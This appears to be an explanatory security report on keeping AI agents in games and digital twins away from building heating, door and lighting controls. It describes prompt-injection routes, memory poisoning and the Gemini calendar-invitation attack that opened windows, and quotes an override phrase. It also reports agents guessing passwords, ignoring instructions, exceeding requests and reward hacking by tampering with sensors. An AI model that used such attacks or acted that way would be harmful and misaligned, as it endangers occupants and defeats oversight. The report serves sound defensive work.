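# Isolating AI agents in game worlds and simulations from building control systems

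## What can join a game world to a building's controls?

Keeping AI agents in virtual worlds apart from building controls is a computer security problem. An agent is a program, usually built on a language model (the technology behind chatbots), that chooses and carries out actions by itself. Many agents act in virtual worlds, meaning games, simulations, and models of real places made with game software. A building automation system consists of the controllers, sensors, servers and networks that run heating, ventilation, lighting, doors and similar equipment. Engineers class it as operational technology, which covers computers and networks that monitor or control physical equipment. Most virtual worlds have no connection to any building, but in the few that do, an action in the virtual world can switch a real lamp on or off or warm a real room.

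A bridge is any component that carries data or commands between a virtual world and a building's systems. It may be a large commercial product or a short script on a hobbyist's laptop. A sandbox is an enclosure that limits which files, networks, devices and services a program can reach. Players also call open-ended games such as Minecraft sandboxes, but that is a different sense of the word. A compromised agent is one that an unauthorized person is steering, or one whose program an attacker has taken over. An agent can also make an error, such as mistaking a request about room 12 for one about room 21. The heating valve responds the same way in either case, so an owner has to plan for both.

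### The agents

The oldest kind of game character is scripted. A designer writes down in advance what the character can say and do, often as a behaviour tree, a branching list of conditions and actions that the game runs through many times a second. A scripted guard with no instruction about thermostats can affect one only if a designer connects it to a lever in the game and lets the guard pull the lever, so the danger comes from that connection.

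Language-model characters keep some of this structure. In an interview that NVIDIA published in 2026, the studio KRAFTON describes how it built PUBG Ally, a computer-controlled teammate that went into public beta that June. Speech recognition turns the player's voice into text. A small language model on the player's machine then calls observation tools, which return plain sentences about the character's weapon, health and surroundings. The model produces speech and chooses actions, but only from those the game already contains. A behaviour tree carries out the actions and handles movement and aiming without waiting for the model. KRAFTON restricted the beta to one map and one mode, with a fixed list of items.

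Other studios are doing similar work. Computer Weekly's *In video games of the future, your AI teammates will actually listen* (2026) describes Ubisoft's prototype Teammates, which converts a spoken order to take cover behind a car into a character's movements. Epic Games' *Developing Personas Overview in Unreal Editor for Fortnite* describes characters for people who build their own worlds inside Fortnite. The characters' language-model replies can trigger events in the game. Epic Games (2026) released its conversation feature in April as an experiment, so creators could try it but not yet publish worlds that used it. Because a reply can trigger an event, a conversation could affect anything someone has connected to that event, including a building's controls.

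Some agents write their own programs, following the pattern of Voyager, which Wang and colleagues built for Minecraft in 2023. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes how a language model proposes a task somewhat harder than those the agent has already managed, then writes a JavaScript function to accomplish it. The system runs the function in the game and returns any error message to the model, which tries again. Once a function works, the system stores it in a library, from which the agent can retrieve it for later tasks. *Lomekwi* (2026) points out that the model, GPT-4, already had basic knowledge of Minecraft from its training.

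Not every Minecraft agent works like this. *Evolving Programmatic Skill Networks* (2026) compares several agents and lists one, ADAM, that selects from 47 functions that people wrote by hand. This difference probably matters more for isolation than how capable the agent is. An agent limited to those functions can do only what they do, while an agent that writes code can do whatever the computer running the code permits, including opening a connection to a machine unrelated to Minecraft if nothing blocks it.

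Mindcraft is an open project for running language models in Minecraft. An early version of its GitHub page warned that the model may write and run insecure code on the user's computer, and that on public servers it is open to injection attacks, in which an outsider slips instructions or code into what a program reads. A later version, preserved in GitHub's *mindcraft*, adds a sandbox for the code but describes it as still vulnerable. Code writing is off by default in both versions.

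Buddy, a descendant of Mindcraft from the game company Riot Games, gives an idea of what such agents could do in late 2026. In *Off-the-Shelf Autonomous Agents for Game Playtesting*, Maniar and Banatt (2026) had it play Dogwood, an unpublished role-playing game, and told it to win. It completed the main quest without a walkthrough, playing unassisted for more than 45 minutes. With a small language model, the median benchmark run cost $0.69, though these runs left out combat. Buddy works mostly from the game's internal data rather than the screen image. It combines a ready-made language model, a ready-made harness (the program that runs the model in a loop and gives it tools), a set of game tools, a Python program that forwards the tool calls, and code inside the game engine that executes them and returns the results. One of the tools runs Python code that the agent writes.

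The harness is the most important thing for a building owner to check. The one Maniar and Banatt used can operate a computer by keyboard and mouse. They switched that ability off for their runs in Dogwood, but someone else might leave it on. An agent of this type is a general computer-using agent with game tools attached, so what it can reach depends much more on the settings and the machine it runs on than on the game.

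*SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, 2025) describes a Google DeepMind agent that receives only video frames from a game and produces text, which software converts into mouse movements and presses of 96 keys. The agent has no access to the game's internal state, and it acts through these inputs rather than by writing programs. This interface blocks many routes to a building's controls, but it would not stop the agent from using a keypress to flip a switch inside the game that a modification has connected to a real lamp.

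### The building

Take the heating in a single office. A sensor on the wall measures 19 °C. A controller, which is a small computer usually mounted near the equipment, holds a setpoint, the target value it tries to maintain, say 21 °C. The controller subtracts the measurement from the setpoint and opens the heating valve according to the difference. In the simplest scheme:

valve opening = K × (setpoint − measured temperature)

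If K is 25% per degree, a difference of two degrees opens the valve halfway. Real controllers usually add a term for how long the difference has lasted, and sometimes one for how fast it is changing, but the principle is the same. Falsifying the measurement to read two degrees too low has the same effect on the valve as raising the setpoint by two degrees, so someone who can alter the sensor's readings can control the valve without sending a command.

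A supervisory server sits above the controllers. It collects readings, keeps schedules, raises alarms and provides the screens that operators use. When an operator types in a new setpoint, the server sends it over the building's network to the controller, often in BACnet, a widely used protocol for building automation. Fans, lights and doors follow the same chain. At a door, a card reader passes a number to a door controller, which compares it with a list from the server and either unlocks the door or keeps it locked.

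Building control systems used to be fairly self-contained. *Cybersecurity for Building Systems*, from the US standards institute NIST, describes increasing connections among a building's own systems and with outside service companies, while some building services move to the cloud. It also notes that most people who work in building services lack expertise in cybersecurity. Each new connection, including one to a virtual model of the building, adds a place where a false value or an unwanted command can enter.

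### Worlds without a link, models that read, twins that write

Most game worlds have no link to any building, so an agent's actions in them cannot affect one. Some simulations without a link still closely resemble the real thing. *Development of a 3D Digital Twin of the Swalmen Tunnel* (2021) describes a model of a road tunnel built in Unity, a common game engine. The model is controlled by a virtual version of a PLC, the industrial computer that runs such equipment in a real tunnel. The virtual PLC uses the same signals and timing as a physical one, except that no signals travel through cables. This makes the model useful for testing control software, but it also means that the form of a signal does not show whether it controls a real fan.

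Other models receive data from a building. In *Data-driven and distributed governance of building facilities management using decentralized autonomous organization* (2026), a small computer in Virginia Tech's Bishop-Favrao Hall gathers temperature, humidity, light, gas and electricity readings and sends them to a three-dimensional model, where people can view them live. The workflow as described sends no commands from the model back to the building. *Artificial intelligence-driven digital twin of a modern house demonstrated in virtual reality* (2022) similarly brings data from a house's sensors into a Unity model.

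Some models can also control a building's equipment. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026), a review of heating and ventilation control, mentions a controller based on such a model that ran a university classroom in Odense, Denmark. Comfort was comparable to that under commercial control strategies, and the controller showed potential to save energy. The software behind it had uniform access to sensors and to actuators, the motors and switches that operate the equipment.

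People call all of these digital twins. A digital twin is a virtual model tied to a real asset by data, but writers disagree on how much of a connection the name requires. *Public and private blockchain for decentralized digital building twins* (2026) treats a two-way flow of data as essential. Yet the Virginia Tech model is called a digital twin although its data flows only one way, and so is the tunnel, although it runs on a virtual controller. An owner therefore can't tell from the name whether a supplier's digital twin can open a valve, and needs to ask.

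A connection should be judged by what it permits, not by what the model currently does with it. Suppose a program only displays temperatures but logs in with an account that is also allowed to change them. Nobody will notice a problem while the program works as intended, but anyone who takes control of it can use the account to change the temperatures.

### Bridges that hobbyists have built

HomeAssistantMC is a Minecraft modification by the developer Codestian that connects the game to Home Assistant, free software that controls lamps, thermostats and other devices in a home. According to HomeAssistantMC's *Introduction*, the game opens a WebSocket connection (a channel that stays open in both directions) and identifies itself with an access token, a secret string used in place of a password. It then receives updates on the state of the devices and can send commands, which Home Assistant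 calls services. CurseForge's *HomeAssistantMC* page gives the example of a block in the game that can put out a signal when a temperature is below 24 °C or a door sensor reads "open". Players can run that signal through their own logic built from redstone, Minecraft's version of electrical wiring, and the mod can then send a command with details such as the brightness of a lamp.

Setting this up takes two lines in a text file in the game's folder, according to HomeAssistantMC's *Configuration* page. One line gives the local or cloud address of the Home Assistant server, and the other gives a long-lived token. These tokens remain valid for ten years, according to Home Assistant's *Authentication API* documentation. They carry the same permissions as the account that created them, according to Hassette's *Creating a Home Assistant Token*, a guide for another program that uses them. Anyone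 who copies the text file can therefore do whatever the account's owner can do through Home Assistant, until somebody revokes the token. On HomeAssistantMC's *Installation* page, Codestian warns that the mod may give the game server full access to the devices in Home Assistant, and strongly recommends a token from a user with fewer privileges for anyone who plans to expose the server to the internet.

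HomeAssistantMC's *FAQ* describes two features that matter for agents. Players can force parts of the world to stay loaded, so automations keep running when nobody is in the game. Home Assistant can also act on Minecraft using command blocks, which execute game commands.

Mine Assistant, an older server plugin, can only turn things on and off. Codestian presents this as a limitation, which it is for players, but it can also help contain a misbehaving agent, which could switch a lamp but not set a thermostat to 30 °C. ComputerCraft, a mod that adds programmable computers to Minecraft, is much less restricted. Codestian notes that these computers can also connect to Home Assistant, with some effort. ComputerCraft wasn't designed as a home-automation bridge, but a player can program it to work as one.

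Mineqtt uses MQTT, a messaging system in which programs publish messages under named topics to a central server, the broker, and other programs subscribe to the topics they want. The mod turns a redstone signal into a message, and a real device that subscribes to the topic responds. Modrinth's *Mineqtt* page suggests connecting a real siren to wake the player when a virtual nuclear reactor is about to explode. The mod logs in to the broker with a username and password. Its developer warns that on a public broker strangers may trigger the player's redstone, send unfiltered data into the world or receive the player's signals, and suggests running a private broker instead. Several game servers can share one broker, so a player in one world may set off the siren of someone whose reactor is in another. FluxCraft, also on Modrinth, publishes a Minecraft server's events to MQTT, including chat and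 commands, so what a player types can reach programs outside the game. Its developers advertise it for triggering automations from gameplay.

A teacher built the smallest of these bridges for Luanti, an open-source platform for block-building games. According to Luanti's *Home Assistant Mod* page, the mod turns real lights and switches on and off through a webhook, a web address that starts a prepared automation when a program calls it. The user enters the Home Assistant address and a webhook token, then connects buttons in the game. The token gives less access than the one HomeAssistantMC uses, because it starts only the automation the owner has set up for it. The teacher used the mod to show pupils some programming, labels it an experimental first draft, and gives no specific advice on security.

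An AI assistant can itself be the bridge, even if nothing in the game connects to the building. Many assistants accept tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting language models to other software. Glama's *Minecraft MCP Bot* lets a language model control a Minecraft character, with a prominent warning that the project does not filter commands and is suitable only for trusted environments. PyPI's *The Unofficial and Awesome Home Assistant MCP Server* lets an assistant control the devices in a home, and similar servers exist for BACnet. If someone installs one of each, a single assistant can control both a Minecraft character and a thermostat, with no separate component between the two to inspect.

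### A commercial platform: Forge Cognition

In offices and hotels, established suppliers provide the equivalent. In October 2026, Honeywell Technologies (2026) announced Forge Cognition, which combines real-time digital twins with AI agents and connects to a customer's existing building systems. The details that follow are the vendor's own account, from a press release. Agents sort alarms, look for early signs of equipment failure and coordinate responses across connected systems. Operators can simulate a change before making it. Customers can choose a manual, semi-autonomous or autonomous mode, and operators can override the platform at any time. The company also says the platform converges information technology with operational technology, which means it links a building's office computer systems with its equipment controls, two sides that security engineers have traditionally tried to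 keep separate.

Pilots are under way at six sites, including a hotel in Dubai, a mall in Singapore and NVIDIA's Voyager campus in California, which is unrelated to the Minecraft agent of the same name. For the NVIDIA site, Honeywell Technologies claims an average reduction of up to 90% in unnecessary alerts, a potential energy saving of up to 10%, and a comfort score above 95%. The platform identified the energy saving, but the figure does not show that it was achieved. None of the figures measures how often an agent changed a setting by itself, or what happened when it chose badly. The trade journal article, Climate Control News' *AI platform for facility operations* (2026), follows the release closely and adds no independent test.

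Forge Cognition is relevant here because it combines a virtual model of a building, agents that reason over the model, and a route to the equipment in one commercial product. It is not a game, and nothing in the announcement suggests that visitors can talk to it. Its possible scale is also different, since the company puts its installed base at more than 300,000 sites, although only the pilots are known to run the new platform. In a November release, Honeywell Technologies (2026) introduced EBI One, a command and control platform for buildings that draws on Forge Cognition to inform what operators do. As described, operators remain in charge of the action and use the agent's output as one source of information.

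### The guide in the lobby

In a hypothetical office, a touchscreen in the lobby shows a model of the building made in a game engine, with live temperatures above the room doors. A guide character that runs on a language model answers visitors' questions, gives them directions, and can pass on requests for a warmer room. When a visitor complains that meeting room 4 is cold, the guide sends a request to a bridge, which forwards it to the supervisory server, and the setpoint goes from 21 °C to 22 °C.

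That is the route the designers had in mind. There are three more.

| Path | Route to the heating |
|---|---|
| The intended bridge | guide → bridge → supervisory server → controller → valve |
| A shared machine or network | guide's program → same computer or network → server or controller → valve |
| A shared cloud account | guide's program → supplier's cloud service → supplier's connection into the building → controller → valve |
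| A trusted display | guide's program → false temperature on the screen → operator → supervisory server → controller → valve |

An attacker can misuse the intended bridge without breaking into anything. For example, a visitor could tell the guide that the facilities manager has approved 30 °C, or ask for heating in the server room instead of meeting room 4. If the guide goes along with the request and the bridge forwards it without checking it, the heating comes on. An honest misunderstanding can have the same result.

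The shared machine comes about by accident during installation. The computer behind the touchscreen may also run the facilities manager's monitoring software because someone used a spare computer for both. Or the touchscreen may have its own computer, but on the same network as the heating controllers. If the guide can write and run code, or if an attacker has taken over its program, commands can go straight to the equipment without passing through the bridge, however good the bridge's rules are. Many BACnet controllers accept commands without checking who sent them.

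A cloud account used only to read temperatures can still connect the model to the heating controls. The model needs room temperatures, the heating supplier offers them through a cloud service, and the quickest way to display them is to log in with the facilities manager's account, which can also change setpoints. A command from the guide's program would then travel over the internet and re-enter the building through the supplier's own connection. A firewall between the lobby computer and the heating controllers would not stop the command, because it would not pass directly between them.

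In the last path, the guide sends no command. The screen shows 16 °C for a room that is at 22 °C, because someone has tampered with the model or the guide's program has mixed up two rooms. The operator, who usually checks the attractive model instead of the server's own screens, turns up the heating. No limit on the guide's permissions would have prevented this, because the operator made the change and was entitled to make it. The log will show a normal change by a normal user.

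Suppose the owner becomes nervous and removes the feature that lets visitors request a warmer room. The intended bridge no longer carries commands, but the shared machine, the manager's account and the operator's habit remain. Making a model read-only is sensible, but it closes only one of the four paths in this office.

### Is this far-fetched?

The Minecraft mod HomeAssistantMC is a niche project. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, lists its last code change as September 2021, and its CurseForge page credits the developer with about 2,100 downloads across four projects. When Hackaday wrote about the mod, one reader dismissed it as a toy and doubted that anyone would run a home with it. One person who liked it warned against connecting it to gas heating or cooking, in case a creeper, a Minecraft monster that explodes, damaged the virtual building. The warning was probably a joke,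 but it fairly describes how an event in a game could operate a real appliance without any attacker or AI.

The objection can be answered by examining each link in the chain separately. In-game events can certainly operate real devices, since the mods above exist to do it. Epic's tools have a documented feature that lets a language model's reply set off an in-game event. Players can also steer language-model characters. PC Gamer's *Judging by the GPT-4o situation, game developers will have a big problem* recounts how a player of *Where Winds Meet* persuaded one that it had fathered a child, then demanded child support. This is one player's story, and a harmless one, but the visitor with the invented approval for 30 °C would also be telling a character something false to change its behaviour. Outside games, researchers have hijacked Google's Gemini assistant and made it operate devices in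 a home. As for mistaking a real system for a simulated one, Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured security evaluations. The evidence linking agents to the equipment of large buildings comes mostly from Honeywell Technologies' own description of its product.

There is no known documented case of an agent in a game world, compromised or mistaken, going on to operate a building's controls. There is also no public record of an installation quite like the lobby guide, which combines a language-model character, conversation with members of the public, and write access to a commercial heating system. Each of these three exists, but in different places. Because there have been few opportunities for an incident, the absence of one is weak evidence of safety and gives no basis for estimating how often one would happen.

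The sceptic is right that, at present, a building with no bridge and no shared machines or accounts is at little risk from a game. The objection is weaker for an owner who is about to install a bridge. Game studios are already building characters that turn conversation into actions, and Creative Bloq's *New AI game engine wants NPCs to remember what you did* describes a toolkit that brings language-model characters with memory to Unity, the engine behind the tunnel and house models described above. Connecting such a character to a home's heating takes an address and a token in a text file.

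## How does an agent in a game come to be compromised?

Suppose someone wants to overheat meeting room 4 through the guide in the lobby. One way is to steer the guide by putting text where its language model will read it, so that the model sends the bridge a request for 30 °C. The attacker can then do only what the guide is allowed to do. If the bridge accepts only setpoints from 19 °C to 23 °C, the attacker can get 23 °C at most.

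The other way is to run code inside the guide's program or the game around it. A running program, called a process, has permission to read certain files and contact certain network addresses. An attacker who gets code into the process gains the same permissions. The code can copy the bridge's access token and send commands without involving the language model. If the limit of 23 °C is a few lines in the guide's own program, the attacker's code skips them, but a separate program can still enforce the limit.

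Each kind of compromise needs its own defence. An owner defends against steering by restricting what the agent may request, on the assumption that someone will eventually talk it into requesting the wrong thing. The owner defends against code execution by installing security updates, isolating the process and keeping passwords out of its reach. Security updates don't stop a game server from passing on a request from an agent that a visitor has deceived, and restricting requests doesn't help if an attacker can bypass the program that checks them.

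A player can compromise an agent that writes code by persuading it to write and run a harmful script. The script has the permissions of the process that runs it. *Agentic AI Security* (Chhabra, Datta and colleagues, 2025), a survey of attacks on agents, cites CVE-2024-5565, a vulnerability in which code generated by a language model let an attacker run arbitrary commands.

### Text that players leave behind

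Prompt injection is text placed in material an agent reads, which the agent follows as an instruction. In direct injection, the person talking to the agent supplies the text. In indirect injection, someone plants it in a web page, message or document that the agent reads later, often while working for somebody else.

Chat is the obvious place for direct injection in a game. *Tricking LLM-Based NPCs into Spilling Secrets* (2025) notes that developers usually govern non-player characters, the characters no human controls, with a written prompt and a background story, and don't rely on the model's built-in safety mechanisms. The guide's rule about heating might therefore be one sentence, which the model processes together with everything the visitor types.

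Some designers use a second model to check players' input. *CriticaLLM* (2026) describes a fantasy role-playing game in which one language model runs the story and another, the judge, validates what players enter. The judge's narrower job should make it harder to manipulate, but it is also a language model and still has to read the attacker's text, so it could be compromised too.

Players can also leave text in a world. Minecraft players can write signs and books, and many online games let players name characters, pets or items. If an agent gets descriptions of its surroundings as plain sentences, as PUBG Ally does, one of those sentences could include a name, chosen by a stranger, that contains an instruction. An agent that sees only video is also vulnerable, because signs appear on the screen. Chhabra and colleagues also describe attacks that hide instructions in images or sound, which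 ordinary text filters miss.

In a digital twin, much of the text an agent reads comes from the building's records, such as room names, equipment labels, alarm descriptions and maintenance notes. A contractor who can edit a maintenance note can insert text that the agent will read, without needing access to the heating system.

### Memories and learned skills

A character with memory can carry an injection from one conversation to the next. The guide might store a visitor's false claim that 30 °C was approved, then act on it a week later, after the attacker has left, when an innocent visitor complains of the cold. Restarting the guide doesn't remove the false memory if it is saved on disk. Chhabra and colleagues call this memory poisoning and stress how hard it is to notice, since the agent keeps acting on the corrupted material.

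Learned skills carry a similar risk. If an attacker gets an agent built like Voyager to save a function with one harmful line, that line runs whenever the agent reuses the function, even if the current conversation contains no suspicious message. Stored functions have an advantage over stored conversations because a programmer can read them. An owner could have someone approve each new function before the agent reuses it, though this loses some of the convenience of an agent that learns by itself.

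### Mods, plug-ins and assets

A mod for Minecraft's Java edition normally runs inside the game's process, so installing it gives its author the same permissions as the game. In June 2023, players discovered malware, later named fractureiser, in mods on the download sites CurseForge and Bukkit. The attackers had taken over developers' accounts, so the infected files appeared under names that players already trusted. The malware stole login details and copied itself into other mods on the same computer.

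HomeAssistantMC, one of the home-automation bridges, keeps its token in a text file that any other mod in the same game can ordinarily read. A mod that adds furniture could therefore leak the token even if the bridge itself is well written.

Assets such as textures, sounds and maps are data and shouldn't run code unless their format allows scripts or the program that opens them has a flaw. They can still contain text for an agent to read. A plug-in that gives an agent a new tool lets an attacker both run code on the computer and feed text to the model, which reads the tool's description to learn when to use it.

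### Log4Shell and the Unity flaw

Log4j is a free library that many Java programs use to write their logs. A flaw in it, known as Log4Shell, became public in December 2021. If a logged message contained a reference in a certain format, the library looked the reference up, and the lookup could fetch and run code from an attacker's server. Minecraft's Java edition logs chat, so a player could type one line and run code on the game server, or on the computers of other players who received the message. Mojang, the studio behind Minecraft, released a corrected version within days and gave separate instructions to people who ran their own servers.

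Log4Shell was a flaw in the Log4j logging library that let attackers compromise a game server by sending a chat message. It did not involve a language model, but when an agent reads the server's chat, both the library and the model process each message. Updating the library stopped the attack however the message was worded, but no update gives the model equivalent protection.

A more recent case is CVE-2025-59489, a flaw that the developer of the Unity game engine disclosed in October 2025. The flaw was in the runtime, the part of the engine that ships inside every finished application. It affected applications for Android, Windows, macOS and Linux built with Unity versions going back to 2017. An attacker who could influence how an application started, for example through a malicious app on the same phone, could make it run the attacker's code with the application's permissions. The attacker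 usually needed some access to the device already, which made the flaw harder to exploit than Log4Shell. Unity reported no evidence that anyone had exploited it.

Updating Unity on the developer's computer does not repair applications already in use, because somebody has to rebuild or patch each one. If a contractor delivered a building's digital twin in 2021 and the owner's maintenance contract has ended, the touchscreen in the lobby may run the old version for years.

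### A calendar invitation that opened the windows

The best-documented case of prompt injection operating equipment in a building involves an assistant outside any game. In *Invitation Is All You Need!*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) used their own accounts to attack Google's Gemini in the live web app, mobile app and Google Assistant. The paper describes 14 attack scenarios, including spam, deleted appointments, stolen email subjects and live video of the user. For one scenario, planting false information in Gemini's long-term memory, they relied on another researcher's earlier demonstration.

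The attack on the home began with a meeting invitation whose title contained the attacker's instructions. The attacker needed only the victim's email address, though the victim's calendar settings determined whether the invitation appeared automatically. The instructions had no effect until the victim asked Gemini about upcoming events. Gemini has a central model, the orchestrator, which plans the work and passes parts of it to specialised agents, such as those for the calendar, email and the home. The calendar agent read the event titles, including the attacker's, and returned them to the orchestrator.

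Google had partly guarded against this by letting only the orchestrator start another agent, so the calendar agent could not call the home agent directly. The researchers got round the rule with text that told the orchestrator to wait until the user typed an ordinary word such as "thanks" and only then call the home agent. When the victim thanked Gemini, it opened the windows, switched on the boiler or operated the lights, depending on the invitation. On the study's website, Nassi, Cohen and Yair distinguish injection, which is the route in, from code execution, which they list as one possible outcome. Here the attacker used permissions that Gemini already had and ran no code on the victim's devices.

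The authors rated each scenario by impact and likelihood. Impact was the worst of four scores, for financial, operational, safety and privacy harm. Likelihood was the average of six scores from 0 to 3, and for the home attacks the calculation was:

(equipment 3 + expertise 2 + opportunity 3 + knowledge 2 + preparation time 3 + user interaction 2) / 6 = 2.5

Anything at or above 2.4 counted as "very likely". The paper rates opening the windows as a critical risk, because a burglar could climb in and a stranger could photograph the occupant. It rates the boiler and the lights as high risks. It reports that 73% of the threats are high to critical, although it lists 10 of 14, or 71%.

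Nassi and colleagues told Google about the attacks in February 2025, and Google asked for 90 days to respond. It then added user confirmations for sensitive actions, stricter handling of suspicious web links, and classifiers that look for injected instructions. Google says it reran the original attacks with many variations and deployed the defences before the researchers published. The Decoder's *Attackers can hijack Google Gemini with a simple prompt* reports the same fixes, but also relies on Google's account. Google called the scenarios theoretical, although the researchers had filmed them on Google's own products.

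The authors estimated that their full set of proposed defences would lower the risk to medium for the windows and to low for the boiler and lights. That estimate assumes an attacker would then need several months, specialised computers and detailed knowledge of the safeguards. The new likelihood score averages about 1.17, just below the 1.2 at which "unlikely" becomes "moderately likely". These figures are reasoned judgements, and the authors did not measure how often attacks got through Google's fixes.

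### From an assistant to a game character

Like other agents, a game character reads text from strangers, and if it has a tool for controlling devices, that text may lead it to use the tool. The delayed trigger would probably work even better in a game lobby, where somebody says "thanks" every few minutes and the attacker can leave before the trigger fires. Dividing the work among several agents doesn't help much if one agent's output goes straight into another's instructions.

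Gemini, however, already had a connection to the victim's home and permission to use it. Most game characters have neither, and an attacker can't create the connection just by talking to the character. The researchers wrote their text for Gemini's particular tools, so it wouldn't work unchanged on a character built by someone else. They also didn't test a commercial building automation system, so their results don't show how easily an agent could operate, for instance, a hotel's ventilation over BACnet.

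Google's confirmations also work less well in the lobby. In a home, the person asked to confirm opening the windows is the victim, who has a good reason to refuse. The person at the lobby screen may be the attacker, who would approve the request. Confirmations there have to go to someone else, such as the facilities manager, who has to read them carefully even when busy.

### How often does injection succeed?

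Developers publish measured rates of compromise in system cards, the documents that describe how they tested a new model. Anthropic's July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5 reports a test built with the security firm Gray Swan, government institutes in Britain and the United States, and other developers. The test uses 1,130 attacks that people found in a competition and that tended to work on several models. The attacks are meant to make an agent do something irreversible, such as deleting data, in 28 scenarios.

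| Model | Success on one attempt | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | not given | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 3.1% | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna (OpenAI) | not given | 43.9% |

Anthropic is comparing its own product with its rivals' here. However, it ran the Claude models without extra safeguards and the others through their public services, which may include some, so that part of the set-up doesn't favour Claude. Gray Swan has since published its own results. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, attackers compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time within 15 attacks and Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were generally more vulnerable. Game developers often want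 a small model that runs on the player's own machine, so the best figures may be a poor guide to how easily a game character can be compromised.

An attacker who keeps adapting does better. In a coding test, Anthropic gave an automated attacker 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios. Against Opus 5 with extended reasoning, only 0.56% of attempts succeeded, but the attacker succeeded at least once in 13 of the 40 scenarios. Probes that inspect incoming material for injected instructions reduced these figures to 0.18% of attempts and 4 scenarios.

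If every attempt had the same independent chance p of succeeding, the chance of at least one success in n attempts would be:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt had an independent p = 0.56% chance of success, at least one of n = 200 attempts would succeed in about 67% of scenarios, roughly twice the 13 in 40 that Anthropic observed. The successes were therefore concentrated in some scenarios, where attacks worked repeatedly, while most scenarios resisted every attempt. An owner can't work out the danger to one particular guide from a published average, because that guide may be more or less vulnerable than the average, and a patient visitor can keep trying all day.

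A model that resists attacks in one kind of program may also not resist them in another. According to VentureBeat, the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, reports that an attack failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the chance of at least one success was 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards.

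### Why a low rate is not a boundary

These rates have fallen quickly. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that on an older Gray Swan test, attackers beat Claude Opus 4.5 on 4.7% of single attempts and 63% of the time within 100 attempts. The two tests differ, so their figures aren't directly comparable, but Opus 5 clearly improved on Opus 4.8 on a single test. In browser tasks, Anthropic allowed 10 attack attempts in each of 129 environments, and none succeeded against Opus 5 with its strongest safeguards on. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that result, but also notes that OpenAI had conceded the previous December that the problem may never be fully solved.

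An agent can be compromised because a language model receives the developer's rules, the visitor's question and the text on a sign as one stream of text. Developers can label the parts and train the model to give the labels weight, but its output still depends on the whole stream, and a new wording can change the result. By contrast, a rule in the bridge that rejects any setpoint above 23 °C will reject 30 °C however the request is worded.

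Training on known attacks helps mainly against similar attacks. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers in Canada, China and Sweden ran two automated attack tools against a small model, Qwen3-4B, then retrained a separate version of it on each tool's findings. One tool produced 7,132 working attacks and the other 4,282. The version trained on the larger collection did worse against unfamiliar attacks, which hijacked it in up to 19 of 40 tasks, compared with 11 for the other version. The researchers chose those 40 tasks because they were known weak spots, so these figures overstate everyday risk, but the same pattern appeared in three of their four set-ups. They think the larger collection consisted mostly of rewordings of a few tricks.

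A better method rewards the attack tool for finding new techniques and trains the agent to check whether each action serves the user's request. With this method, ready-made attacks succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on average. Attackers who rewrote their text over around 250 tries still exploited up to 10% of the weak spots.

A filter examines text before the model reads it, and a stricter filter catches more attacks but also discards more useful material. PromptGuard, a filter in the same experiment, blocked one attack slightly more often than the new training method did. But it also discarded documents the agent needed, so the agent finished only 16.19% of its real tasks. A strict filter on the guide might discard a genuine complaint about a cold room because the visitor wrote "please ignore my last message", while a looser one would let some attacks through.

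Tests also can't include attacks that nobody has thought of yet. In a commissioned test of the coding tool Claude Code, no injections succeeded in 720 runs, but one researcher's targeted attack later succeeded roughly 60 to 80% of the time on a small sample (Heaton, 2026, *The safety number that was zero until someone tried*).

Training and filtering are still worth having. A well-defended model may be enough protection for a hobbyist whose character can only switch one lamp. But if a guide can change a building's heating and anyone can talk to it, the owner should choose its permissions on the assumption that a prompt injection will eventually succeed.

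### Harm with no attacker

An agent can also do damage when nobody has interfered with it. Chhabra and colleagues use the term "unintentional prompt injection" to describe how a badly worded request can accidentally override an agent's standing instructions, and how its behaviour can drift during a long conversation. In other cases, the agent understands its task well enough but pursues it in a way its owner would never have allowed.

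Anthropic found examples while monitoring its own use of Opus 5 before release. An early version was accidentally logged out of a service, guessed common passwords, and eventually found another way in that someone had left open. A nearly finished version used a command-line tool to fetch a web page despite a clear instruction not to, because it reasoned that the rule didn't really apply. Attempts to get round safety filters or network restrictions appeared in fewer than 0.01% of the responses Anthropic monitored. During training, the model also often did more than the user had asked for. In one session, the user wanted some code explained, and the model fixed a fault in it without asking.

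Someone in an office might ask the agent why meeting room 4 is cold and find that it has already changed the setpoint. If the owner tells an agent to clear the "room too warm" alarm, it could turn down the heating, but it could also raise the temperature at which the alarm sounds or adjust the sensor to read too low. Adjusting the sensor would clear the alarm while opening the heating valve further.

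Researchers call this kind of shortcut reward hacking. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. iAfrica reports rates from 0.8% of runs for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. None of the published descriptions mentions a thermostat, so the figures don't establish how often an agent would tamper with a sensor. They do show that cheating rates vary widely between models even when nobody is attacking them.

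An injection filter can't catch these cases, because nobody planted any text. Nor can it catch an agent that mistakes a real heating system for a simulated one and experiments on it freely. A limit on what the agent may change still works, because it applies whatever the agent's reason. An agent without permission to adjust sensors can't clear the alarm that way, whether the idea came from a visitor or from its own reasoning.

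## What keeps the agent's code inside its own machine?

If an attacker gets code running inside the lobby guide's program, the enclosure around that program limits what the code can reach. Enclosures differ mainly in how much they share with the host, the computer they run on. The most important shared part is usually the kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls files, network connections and devices. A program can't use these directly, so it sends the kernel a request, called a system call, which the kernel carries out or refuses. Linux has more than 300 system calls, and a bug in the code behind any of them could let a program do something it isn't allowed to do.

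### Inside the game's process

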